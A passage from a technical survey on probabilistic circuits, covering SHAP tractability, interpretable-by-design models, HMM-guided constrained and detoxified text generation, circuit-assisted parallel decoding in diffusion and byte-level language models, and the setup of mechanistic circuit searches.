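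The first experiment used handwritten 3s and 5s from the MNIST dataset, with each pixel made black or white. The classifier was a forest of six trees with an accuracy of 98.63%, and a PC with 10,124 nodes modelled the images. Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, which also looks for a small set of inputs that determines the prediction, but tests each set on perturbed copies of the input instead of drawing from a model of the data. They set Anchors to target a same-decision probability of 0.95 and averaged the results over 50 test images.

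| Explanation | Same-decision probability | Expected log-odds (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Sufficient explanation, same size as Anchors | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Sufficient explanation, up to 10 pixels | 0.99 | 3.11 |
| Sufficient explanation, up to 30 pixels | 1.00 | 3.75 |

The same-decision probabilities are estimates from 10,000 samples per explanation. The chosen pixels were mostly in the upper part of the image, where a 3 and a 5 differ. Some were black pixels where the other digit would have had a stroke. Anchors took 454 seconds per image on average. The new method, using 16 threads, took 45 seconds for explanations of the same size and 347 seconds for 30-pixel explanations.

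The comparison favours the new method because the samples came from the same PC that the method used to choose its explanations. If that PC models the images poorly, the true same-decision probabilities could be quite different. Still, Anchors fell far short of its 0.95 target when the hidden pixels were sampled from a model of real images.

The task in the second experiment was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using 11 features from the adult dataset. Logical explanations needed 4.3 features on average. Sufficient explanations with two features already had an average same-decision probability of 0.95, so giving up certainty made explanations much shorter. Anchors did just as well, with a same-decision probability of 0.98 from about two features, so only the digit experiment shows an advantage over Anchors.

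### SHAP values

A sufficient explanation doesn't measure how much each input contributed. SHAP values do, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. We reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much the expected prediction changes at each step. An input's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are visible, then

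$$\mathrm{SHAP}(i) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the example, revealing X1 first raises the expected prediction from 0.456 to 0.735, and revealing it after X2 raises it from 0.76 to 1. The average of the two increases is 0.260. The same calculation for X2 gives 0.284. The two values add up to 0.544, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the expected prediction with no inputs visible.

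Many implementations assume that the inputs are independent. Here that would make the probability of (1,1) equal to 0.62 × 0.60 = 0.372, and the SHAP values would become 0.304 for X1 and 0.324 for X2. Only the assumed distribution has changed. If the inputs are dependent, an exact calculation under the independence assumption still gives the wrong values.

### When exact SHAP values are tractable

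With independent inputs, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the classifier's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* for any function computable in polynomial time. One direction is easy because the SHAP values add up to the actual output minus the expected output, so subtracting their sum from the actual output gives the expected output.

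The other direction has to avoid going through every subset. Suppose the inputs are binary and we are explaining the case where all of them are 1. Let $v_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all sets of $k$ inputs. Now change each input's probability of being 1 from $p$ to $(p+z)/(1+z)$, and call the new expected output $E_z$. Then

$$\sum_k z^k v_k = (1+z)^n E_z.$$

In the independent version of the example, the right-hand side is $(0.62+z)(0.60+z) = 0.372 + 1.22z + z^2$. The coefficients are the expected output with no inputs visible, the sum of the two expected outputs with one visible (0.60 and 0.62), and the output with both visible. For a larger classifier we can't read off the coefficients, but computing $E_z$ for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations for them. Finding the coefficients once with an input fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0 gives that input's SHAP value.

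SHAP values are therefore tractable under independence for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. They are intractable for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing its expected output is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, even if all inputs are equally likely. Their proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. With very large weights, the sigmoid is almost a step function, so the expected output is almost exactly the fraction of subsets whose sum exceeds a threshold. The drop in this fraction when the threshold moves from just below half the total to just above it gives the number of subsets that sum to exactly half. The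 problem is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units.

When inputs are dependent, SHAP values can be NP-hard to compute even for a simple function, such as one that returns the class variable of a naive Bayes distribution. Each SHAP value averages over exponentially many expected predictions. Given the features in $S$, the probability of the class is a sigmoid of a sum with one term per feature, so averaging over the subsets resembles computing the expected output of a logistic regression. The result also applies to PCs, because a small decomposable PC can represent any naive Bayes distribution. The PC can compute any one of these expected predictions in one pass, but there is probably no fast method for the SHAP values. Going through every subset is still possible for the 11 features of the income data, which have 2,048 subsets, but not for 784 pixels.

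Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard even when the distribution is the training data itself, although one pass over the data gives the expected output of any function. TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for decision trees, therefore can't be fixed to compute these values exactly in polynomial time unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

A fast direct method exists when the classifier is a deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuit and the inputs are independent. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, illustrate such a classifier with a circuit for accepting conference papers. To be accepted, a paper must follow the guidelines and either contain a deep theoretical result, or contain none but offer both a new framework and nice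 applications. Because the second alternative excludes papers with a deep theoretical result, no paper can satisfy both alternatives, which makes the circuit deterministic.

The algorithm computes the sums $v_k$ for every gate, from the inputs upwards. For an input with observed value 1, $v_0$ is its probability of being 1 and $v_1$ is 1. At an "or" gate, we can add the sums of the two branches because the gate is deterministic, once both branches cover the same variables. At an "and" gate, the branches share no variables, so we multiply their lists of sums as polynomials. In our example, the lists (0.62, 1) and (0.60, 1) combine into (0.372, 1.22, 1), the same coefficients as before.

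The longer journal version, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021), shows that dropping either property makes the problem #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. Under standard complexity assumptions, it also rules out a fast approximation with a guaranteed relative error for formulas that join several "and" clauses with "or". Even telling which of two inputs has the higher SHAP value is hard for these formulas. Good approximation methods exist for counting their solutions, so sampling can work well for the count without guaranteeing an accurate explanation.

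### Other versions of SHAP

These results concern conditional SHAP, in which the hidden inputs follow their distribution given the visible ones. Interventional SHAP draws the hidden inputs from their overall distribution and ignores the visible values. Baseline SHAP replaces them with fixed reference values. For the example, the three versions give these results:

| Version | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
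| Conditional | 0.260 | 0.284 |
| Interventional | 0.262 | 0.282 |
| Baseline, with (0,0) as reference | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Conditional and interventional SHAP nearly agree here, but they measure different things. Suppose the classifier returned X1 and ignored X2. At (1,1), conditional SHAP would still give X2 a value of 0.07, because seeing X2 = 1 makes X1 = 1 more likely. Interventional SHAP would give X2 a value of 0, which is better if we want to know which inputs the classifier uses. But it may test the classifier on combinations of values that never occur in practice.

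Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that the choice of SHAP version can determine whether computing it is tractable. For inputs that follow an HMM, they compute interventional and baseline SHAP in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. Conditional SHAP is #P-hard in the same setting. It requires dividing by the probability of the visible values, which is different for every subset. Without that division, the sum over subsets can be computed one input at a time along the chain, much like the HMM calculation in the previous section. Even baseline SHAP remains hard to compute for tree ensembles that classify by voting and for the neural networks they studied.

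*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) later extended the positive results to tensor trains, which compute a function by multiplying a chain of matrices, one for each input. If both the classifier and the input distribution have this form, a parallel computer can find exact interventional SHAP values in time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The paper also covers binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Computing SHAP values for these networks is hard even when their depth is fixed, but takes polynomial time if the width of their layers stays below a fixed bound. Networks in practical use are usually wide, so the polynomial-time result helps only with a restricted class.

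### Neural probabilistic circuits

Instead of explaining a finished classifier, one can build the explanation into the model. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, split image classification into two steps. A neural network looks at the image $x$ and gives a probability for each value of several named attributes, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A PC over the attributes and the class then turns these into class probabilities:

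$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a) \prod_k P(a_k \mid x).$$

This formula assumes that the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class and are independent of each other given the image.

Training has three stages. The first trains the network to recognise the attributes. The second builds the circuit, either from data with LearnSPN or by hand from rules such as "circle, red, slash, no entry". In the handmade version, each rule becomes a product node, and a single sum node weights the rules by how often they occur. The third trains the network and the circuit together to improve the class predictions. The model's error is at most the sum of the errors on the individual attributes plus twice the circuit's error, where each error is a distance between the learned and true distributions.

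The table gives percentage accuracy on four datasets. The concept bottleneck model also predicts named properties first, but then uses a linear layer to choose the class.

| Model | Sum of two digits | Traffic signs | Faces (127 classes) | Animals (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99.06 | 99.94 | 36.96 | 93.35 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98.61 | 99.81 | 16.55 | 82.29 |
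| Learned circuit | 99.17 | 99.89 | 33.74 | 87.28 |
| Handmade circuit | 99.19 | 99.94 | 31.73 | 68.52 |

Named attributes thus cost almost nothing on the two easy datasets, but about six percentage points on the animals even with the learned circuit.

The most probable explanation of a prediction is the combination of attribute values that contributes the largest term to the sum above. If the model reads two handwritten digits and predicts a total of 11, eight pairs could produce that total, and the explanation might be 7 and 4. Finding this combination is generally hard for a circuit that isn't deterministic, so Chen and colleagues try every combination, which is feasible with few attributes. They also compute counterfactual explanations for wrong predictions by adjusting the attribute probabilities to make the correct class as likely as possible. In one case, changing the second digit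 from 4 to 9 corrected the total from 11 to 16.

Among correct predictions, the most probable explanation matched the true attributes almost every time, except with the handmade circuit on the animals. This is good evidence that the second step usually works as intended, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises the attributes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the network remains a black box and might, for example, infer an attribute from the background.

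### Whether the circuit itself is readable

Chen and colleagues call their model interpretable by design, partly because its circuit has a probabilistic meaning. For PCs in general, this claim combines the idea that a PC gives exact answers about its inputs, such as an expected prediction, with the idea that a person can understand its graph by looking at it. The first doesn't imply the second. The circuit for the 11 income features had 22,899 nodes, and nobody needed to read them to compute the explanations. An HMM with 10,000 hidden states, written out as a circuit for a text of 100 tokens, has about a million state nodes, and the states have no names.

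A defender of PCs can reply that every sum node, however many there are, is still a hidden switch whose position we can infer for any input. At (1,1), the switch in our example is set to the first product with probability 0.947. In a neural probabilistic circuit with handmade rules, we can even say what the switch represents, because each of its positions is a rule.

This reply is weak because the same distribution can have different switches. Suppose a second circuit also has two products. The first has weight 0.62, always sets X1 to 1, and sets X2 to 1 with probability 0.735. The second has weight 0.38, always sets X1 to 0, and sets X2 to 1 with probability 0.379. This circuit gives all four combinations the same probabilities as the original, up to rounding, so the expected predictions and SHAP values are the same too. But its switch always matches the value of X1, so at (1,1) the first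 product has probability 1. We can't determine from the data which of the two switches is the real one.

The second circuit is easier to read because it is deterministic. In a deterministic circuit, a complete input determines which branch is taken at every switch it reaches, so each switch stands for some property of the inputs. In a circuit converted from a decision tree, that property is the test at a split, but in other deterministic circuits it could be a complicated condition that is hard to put into words. In a circuit that isn't deterministic, a switch learned from data may not correspond to any property we would recognise. We can draw samples from each of its branches and suggest a name, but the name is a hypothesis to test, as it would be for a neuron.

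## Combining a probabilistic circuit with a language model

To make an autoregressive language model write a text that mentions a certain word, follows a fixed format or stays polite, we need to know at each step how likely the rest of the text is to meet that condition. The language model would have to sum over every possible continuation to compute this. A PC can do such sums exactly, so researchers let the language model propose the next token and use a PC to look ahead. A PC can also help a language model generate several tokens at once without producing nonsensical combinations.

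### Guiding the next token

Let $\alpha$ be the condition and $x_{<t}$ the text so far. By Bayes' rule, a language model that takes the condition into account should choose its next token from

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \;\propto\; p_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p_{LM}(\alpha \mid x_{<t}, x_t).$$

The first factor is the model's ordinary output. The second is the intractable one, and the method replaces it with the probability that an HMM gives to the same event:

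$$p_{guided}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \;\propto\; p_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p_{HMM}(\alpha \mid x_{<t}, x_t).$$

In the earlier example, the HMM had just emitted a 1, and the next symbol would come from state A with probability 0.682 and from state B with probability 0.318. State A emits 1 with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.3, and the HMM stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Suppose the condition is "at least one 1 in the next two tokens", and the language model gives 1 a probability of 0.3.

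If the next token is 1, the condition is already met. If it is 0, the token after it has to be 1. A 0 is more typical of state B, so it lowers the probability of state A from 0.682 to 0.380. From state A, the chance that the following token is 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and from state B it is 0.35. After a 0, the condition therefore has probability 0.380 × 0.75 + 0.620 × 0.35 = 0.502.

| Next token | Language model | HMM's probability of the condition | Product | Guided probability |
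|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.461 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.502 | 0.351 | 0.539 |

If the guided model generates a 0 first, the HMM multiplies the probability of a second 0 by zero, so the next token must be 1. The finished text therefore meets the condition even if the HMM approximates the language model poorly, but a poor approximation distorts the relative probabilities of the texts that meet it. For example, if the language model would again give 1 a probability of 0.3 after a 0, the exact probability of 1 as the first token would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.588, not 0.461.

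### Training the HMM

To distil the language model into an HMM, one samples many texts from the model, fits the HMM to them with expectation-maximisation, and then keeps the HMM fixed. Training does not use the condition, so the same HMM works for any condition that it can handle, but each new language model needs its own HMM. The HMM is trained only to predict the text, so its hidden states need not resemble the transformer's internal computation.

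These HMMs are large. One with 4,096 hidden states and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 17 million transition probabilities and 524 million emission probabilities. The designer also has to choose how many texts to sample and which prompts to use, if any, and the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

### Keywords and automata

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) describes two earlier systems by Zhang and colleagues that established the method, GeLaTo (2023) and Ctrl-G (2024). GeLaTo used a distilled HMM to make a language model include given keywords. Ctrl-G extended this to any condition that a deterministic finite automaton can check. Such an automaton reads a text one token at a time, and each token and the current state determine the next state. It accepts the text if it ends in a designated state. The condition in our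 example needs two states, "no 1 yet" and "1 seen". Other automata can count words or look for a phrase.

Ctrl-G tracks the HMM's state $z$ and the automaton's state $s$ together. Let $\delta(s, x)$ be the state that the automaton enters after reading $x$ in state $s$, and let $V_t(z, s)$ be the probability of eventually meeting the condition if the two are in states $z$ and $s$ after token $t$. With $z'$ for the HMM's next state and $x$ for the next token,

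$$V_t(z, s) = \sum_{x,\,z'} V_{t+1}(z', \delta(s, x))\; P(x \mid z')\; P(z' \mid z).$$

Ctrl-G computes the probabilities backwards from the last token, where they are 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. The values 0.75 and 0.35 above are the entries for "no 1 yet" with one token left. None of these values depend on the text so far, so Ctrl-G can compute them all before generation starts. During generation, it only updates its probability distribution over the hidden state and looks up the precomputed values.

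*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this method with a version of GPT-2 on CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write a sentence containing certain words. All of the method's sentences contained the required words, compared with 47.0% for FUDGE, which trains a classifier to judge unfinished texts, and 98.8% for A\*esque, which uses a heuristic estimate of the future text. The HMM's sentences were also slightly closer to human-written ones, with a BLEU-4 score (a measure of overlapping word sequences) of 0.290, compared with 0.246 for FUDGE and 0.282 for A\*esque.

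### Conditions about meaning

No small automaton can decide whether a text is toxic. TRACE, a system that Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, introduced for such conditions, uses a classifier that gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in the text:

$$p(s \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_i w(x_i).$$

Here $s$ is the desired property, such as being non-toxic. Because the formula is a product with one factor per token, the HMM can average it over all possible continuations in the same backward pass.

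Suppose that 1 is a rude word with weight 0.2, that 0 has weight 1, and that two tokens remain. The expected weight of the last token is 0.40 if the HMM is in state A at the first token and 0.72 if it is in B. Choosing 1 makes A more likely, so the continuation has an expected weight of 0.2 × 0.448 = 0.090. Choosing 0 gives 0.598. After we multiply these by the language model's probabilities, 0.3 for 1 and 0.7 for 0, and rescale, the probability of 1 is 0.060. It would be 0.079 if we ignored the last token. Looking ahead lowers the probability because, under the HMM, one rude word makes another more likely.

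Weng and colleagues fit the weights on texts scored by an existing classifier, minimising the squared error in the logarithm of the score. The logarithm emphasises texts with scores near zero, which are the toxic ones. They tested TRACE on 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with 25 continuations per prompt. DPO, in the table below, fine-tunes the language model itself on pairs of better and worse answers. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model.

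| GPT-2 Large | Highest toxicity per prompt, on average | Chance of any toxic continuation | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stricter setting | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |

TRACE was as effective as DPO without making the text more repetitive, and generation took only about 10% longer. GPT-4's ratings of the methods differed less on a larger model, Gemma-2B. For non-toxicity, it rated TRACE's texts 4.69, DPO's 4.65 and the unguided model's 4.39. It rated DPO's texts as more fluent than TRACE's.

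The classifier is simple, so it is quick to adapt. Weng and colleagues fitted weights for 76 fictional and historical characters, from about 300 questions and answers each, in roughly three seconds per character. To combine two properties, such as political and non-toxic, one multiplies their weights. But the classifier ignores word order, so it penalises "stupid" equally in "not stupid" and in an insult. The role-play shows the same limitation. Asked as Thor to define freedom, the model mentioned Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god", as one would expect from a method that favours a character's vocabulary. Even so, TRACE did better at detoxification than systems with neural classifiers, including FUDGE. Those systems must estimate from an unfinished text how it will end, and for this task their rough estimates worked less well than an exact average of a cruder classifier.

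### When the HMM fits badly

Guidance can go wrong if the HMM underestimates or overestimates the chance of meeting the condition later. Suppose the HMM in the first example had put the chance of a later 1 at 0.05 instead of 0.502. The guided probability of an immediate 1 would then be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.896, so the model would be too likely to meet the condition immediately. If the HMM had put the chance at 1.0, the guided probability would stay at 0.3. The model would generate as if there were no condition, and a 1 would have to be forced in at the end if none had appeared.

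Deng and colleagues observed the first problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They required the answer to contain the phrase "The final answer is". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Prompt only | Ctrl-G | DECO-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3 | 61.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 88.7 | 91.7 |

With Ctrl-G, Llama always included the phrase but often wrote it immediately, without reasoning first. One problem asked for the chance that two lottery tickets both win, when the first has a 20% chance of winning and the second is three times as likely to win. Llama's whole answer was "The final answer is 0.36", but the correct answer is 0.12.

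The cause was the HMM's training text. Ctrl-G trains its HMM on text that the language model generates without a prompt, and a chat model without a prompt tends to produce greetings and offers of help. DECO-G, Deng and colleagues' system, trains its HMM on more than a million responses to 1,000 instructions. It also leaves the formatting rules out of the language model's prompt and uses the HMM to enforce them. The comparison on Llama is the best evidence that the new training text helps, because on the Qwen models Deng and colleagues also squared the HMM's factor to strengthen the guidance.

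The amount of text seems to matter less than the kind. When Weng and colleagues increased the number of samples for Gemma-2B from one million to ten million, the average highest toxicity fell only from 0.195 to 0.189. The two tasks are very different, though, and producing a fixed phrase may require a more accurate HMM than applying a gradual preference for polite words.

DECO-G also saves time by using only the 200 most probable of the HMM's 4,096 hidden states at each step, which hold about 98% of the probability. This cuts the HMM's arithmetic to about 0.5% of the language model's. Generation still took 67% longer than without guidance, so counting operations greatly understates the added time. Ctrl-G took three and a half times as long as unguided generation.

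### Giving the HMM a better view of the context

Even when trained on suitable text, an HMM retains little information about earlier words. Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave an HMM the text "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". Its predictions for the next word hardly changed, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely after "coach".

The HMM carries information about the past only in its current hidden state, so with $H$ states, the past and the future can share at most $\log_2 H$ bits of information. With 4,096 states, that is 12 bits. Doubling the number of states adds one bit but quadruples the size of the transition table.

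Yidou-Weng and colleagues instead try to use the available bits better. They let the transformer read the text so far and predict the probability of each hidden state, and the HMM takes over from there:

$$q(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{z_t} q_{enc}(z_t \mid x_{\le t})\; q(x_{>t} \mid z_t).$$

Only the second factor has to be tractable, so the first can come from any neural network. In the default version, this network is a single linear layer on top of the last hidden vector, which the transformer already computes. Running the transformer again for every candidate token would be far too slow, so the method computes the belief once, before the next token, and updates it for all candidates with one ordinary HMM step. The transition and emission probabilities are the same for every text, so the backward pass still needs to run only once.

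The hybrid's perplexity was 10–15% lower than that of a standard HMM, and 60% lower for the next token, where the context matters most. On CommonGen, BLEU-4 rose from 0.290 to 0.321, and every sentence still met the condition. Detoxification hardly improved, with average maximum toxicity falling from 0.163 to 0.152 and the probability of a toxic continuation from 0.016 to 0.015, possibly because a classifier that only adds up scores for individual words gains little from a more precise forecast. Unlike a plain HMM, the hybrid can also condition on an image, because the transformer can convert the image into a distribution over the hidden state. On captions for hateful memes, guidance reduced maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188 but raised perplexity from 2.36 to 3.56.

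Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried Monarch matrices, which allow an HMM to have more hidden states for the same amount of computation. An HMM with 16,384 states and Monarch matrices was not clearly better than one with 1,024 states and ordinary matrices, which needed about as much computation.

### Nested structure

Program code and data formats such as JSON contain nested brackets. Checking that the brackets match requires keeping track of which ones are still open, and a finite automaton needs a separate state for every possible list of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket nested up to 20 deep, there are about two million such lists. A pushdown automaton avoids needing so many states by keeping the open brackets on a stack, where it can only add or remove items at the top.

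Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, show how to combine an HMM with a pushdown automaton in polynomial time. Before the automaton can reach anything lower in the stack, it has to remove the top item. If $v$ is the top item and $W$ the rest, the chance of emptying the stack in exactly $n$ tokens is

$$P(vW \text{ in } n) = \sum_{u} P(v \text{ in } u)\; P(W \text{ in } n-u),$$

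leaving out the states of the HMM and the automaton, which the full formula also sums over. Suppose two brackets are open and each token is an opening or a closing bracket with equal probability. Removing one bracket takes one token with probability 0.5 and three tokens with probability 0.125. The chance of removing both in exactly four tokens is therefore 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.125. The algorithm only has to store probabilities for single items, and it can combine them for any stack.

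Scribner and colleagues checked their system, PASTA-G, against brute-force sums for sequences of up to ten tokens, and the probabilities were identical. They also timed it on balanced brackets of a single kind. As the sequences got longer, PASTA-G's running time grew quadratically, while Ctrl-G's grew exponentially. This comparison is unfair to Ctrl-G, because the exponential growth came from the larger-than-necessary automaton that Scribner and colleagues built for the test. An automaton for one kind of bracket can count how many are open, so it needs only one state per level of nesting. A finite automaton can't avoid exponential growth when there are two or more kinds of bracket.

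Scribner and colleagues tested PASTA-G's probabilities on random HMMs with two hidden states, and did not report any text that a language model generated under its guidance. A realistic HMM could be a problem because the stored table grows with the square of the number of hidden states. With 4,096 hidden states, one automaton state, two stack symbols and 100 tokens, the table would have more than three billion entries. Language models also split text into tokens that don't match the symbols of a programming language, and PASTA-G does not yet handle this.

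### Why independent predictions give "San York"

A masked diffusion language model can fill in several tokens at each step, but it predicts a separate distribution for each position. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao et al., 2026) gives the example of "He is from" followed by two masked tokens. Suppose the model gives "New" and "York" a probability of 0.7 each, and "San" and "Diego" 0.3 each. If it samples the two positions independently, it produces "San York" with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and "New Diego" equally often, so 42% of its answers are nonsense.

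A better transformer wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from the form of the output. The same model gives sensible answers when it fills in one token and then conditions on it to fill in the other, but this is slower than filling in both in parallel. The model also can't output a full joint distribution, because a table of all pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries.

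The solution of Li and colleagues, called CoDD, multiplies the network's independent predictions by a PC that has learned which tokens go together:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{PC}(x) \prod_i p_i(x_i).$$

Suppose the PC gives "San Diego" a probability of 0.6 and "New York" 0.4, using a sum node over two product nodes. To find the constant $Z$, we average the network's probabilities over each input node's distribution, then run an ordinary upward pass. The first product node has the value 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the second 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so $Z$ = 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25. "New York" then has probability 0.196 / 0.25 = 0.784, "San Diego" has 0.216, and the nonsense combinations have 0. Two PCs normally need a shared vtree before we can multiply them, but the network's independent predictions can be split along any product node, so any decomposable PC works here.

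The product can overstate the network's confidence because it counts the network's higher probability for New York twice, once for each position. "New York" has a probability of 0.784 in the product, higher than the network's 0.7, even though the PC alone gives San Diego the higher probability.

### What CoDD achieves

Li and colleagues use an HMM with 1,024 hidden states as the PC, covering windows of 32 tokens. They leave the transformer unchanged, compute its predictions for the training texts in advance, and train only the HMM, which takes about three hours on one graphics processor. The PC lowers the probability of the correct text when 80% or more of the tokens are masked, so CoDD only switches it on later. Li and colleagues think the PC hurts early on because one fixed PC can't capture both the loose relations in a mostly masked text and the tight ones in a nearly finished text.

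Sampling also requires a compromise. Language models usually sharpen their distributions before sampling by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them, but the rescaling is #P-hard for a PC. CoDD instead picks a branch at each sum node and then sharpens only the token distributions it reaches. Alternatively, it can sample the tokens one by one from the PC, which takes much less compute than running the transformer for each token.

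The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that Dream, a diffusion language model with seven billion parameters, solved with different numbers of steps. With fewer steps, Dream has to fill in more tokens in each step. The entropy rule first fills in the positions where the model is least uncertain, and CoDD uses the same rule.

| Steps | Dream, entropy rule | With CoDD | Dream, best other rule |
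|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 71.3 | 74.8 | 70.4 |
| 128 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 56.1 |
| 64 | 34.0 | 56.4 | 40.1 |

The increase from 34.0% to 56.4% at 64 steps is the most impressive result, but part of it comes from the choice of rule, since Dream reached 40.1% without a PC when it used a different rule. A second diffusion model, LLaDA, improved by at most 2.3 points on GSM8K with 64 steps, and under one rule it didn't improve at all. The results were worse on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. With 64 steps, CoDD raised Dream's score from 8.0% to 10.9%, but Dream reached 26.1% with another rule and no PC. A PC can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost to parallel prediction in some settings, but choosing the right order for filling in the tokens can matter more.

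CoDD slowed Dream down by only about 4–5%. In open-ended writing, it made the text more probable according to a separate language model, but slightly more repetitive. Counting the network's predictions twice may contribute to this, since it pushes the model towards text it already assigns high probability.

### Drafting several bytes at once

Autoregressive models have the same problem when they predict several tokens in one pass. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read and write single bytes, roughly one per letter. If such a model is asked for a capital of South Africa, assigns equal probability to Cape Town and Pretoria, and predicts each byte independently, it might answer "Cretoria".

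In MTPC, the transformer produces new sum weights and input distributions for the PC at every step, whereas CoDD uses the same PC for all texts. The designer chooses the circuit's shape. The simplest is a single product node, which predicts each token independently. A sum node over several such products adds one hidden variable, an HMM adds a chain of them, and a binary tree repeatedly splits the window in half.

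MTPC treats the predicted bytes as a draft that the original model checks, a technique called speculative decoding. The original model computes its own probabilities for all the drafted bytes in one pass. MTPC always accepts a byte if the original model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft did. Otherwise, it accepts the byte with a probability equal to the original model's probability divided by the draft's, so a byte with probability 0.8 in the draft and 0.4 in the original model is accepted half the time. At the first rejection, MTPC discards the rest of the draft, and a correction step ensures that the output follows the original model's distribution exactly. A better PC therefore speeds up generation without affecting the quality of the text.

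EvaByte, a model with 6.5 billion parameters, was tested with a window of eight bytes. With independent predictions, it accepted an average of 5.19 bytes per draft and produced 176 bytes per second. A sum over 32 products raised these figures to 5.88 and 191. With 128 products, the model accepted 6.02 bytes, but its speed fell to 182 bytes per second because the larger circuit took longer to run. For windows of 16 bytes, the HMM had the highest acceptance rates, but it was slow because it has to sample its hidden states one after another, while a binary tree can sample both halves of the window in parallel.

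The best version of EvaByte used a binary tree and was 5.15 times as fast as generating one byte at a time. A byte-level version of Llama 3.2 became 2.24 times as fast. Both were 1.17 times as fast as the best system with independent predictions, so most of the speed-up comes from predicting several bytes at once rather than from the PC. When EvaByte always picks the most likely byte instead of sampling, independent prediction can be faster than the more complex circuits. Grivas and colleagues suggest this is because EvaByte's original training already assumed independence.

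All these tests were in English and processed one request at a time. Extending the method to ordinary tokens is difficult because the memory needed for predictions during training grows with the product of the context length, window size, vocabulary size and number of mixture components. Contexts of 8,192 bytes, windows of eight, 32 components and a vocabulary of 256 byte values require storing about half a billion numbers. A vocabulary a hundred times larger would require more than 50 billion, and Grivas and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory could then handle only about four components.

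## Setting up a circuit search in a trained network

The systems in the previous section change what a language model writes without showing how the transformer arrives at its predictions. To learn how, researchers look for a mechanistic circuit inside it. They first have to choose prompts, a measure of the output, the parts of the network to test and a way to disable those parts. They have no standard method for doing this. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

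### The behaviour and its prompts

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task suits a circuit search because the answer is a single token and researchers can generate thousands of prompts by changing the names, places and objects in a few templates. The model must also do the task well, or there may be no consistent mechanism to find.

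Whether the model does this task well depends on how success is measured. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on 100,000 such prompts. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it also counts words other than the two names as wrong answers. A circuit that explains the choice between Mary and John does not necessarily explain why the model expects a name at all.

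### A paired prompt

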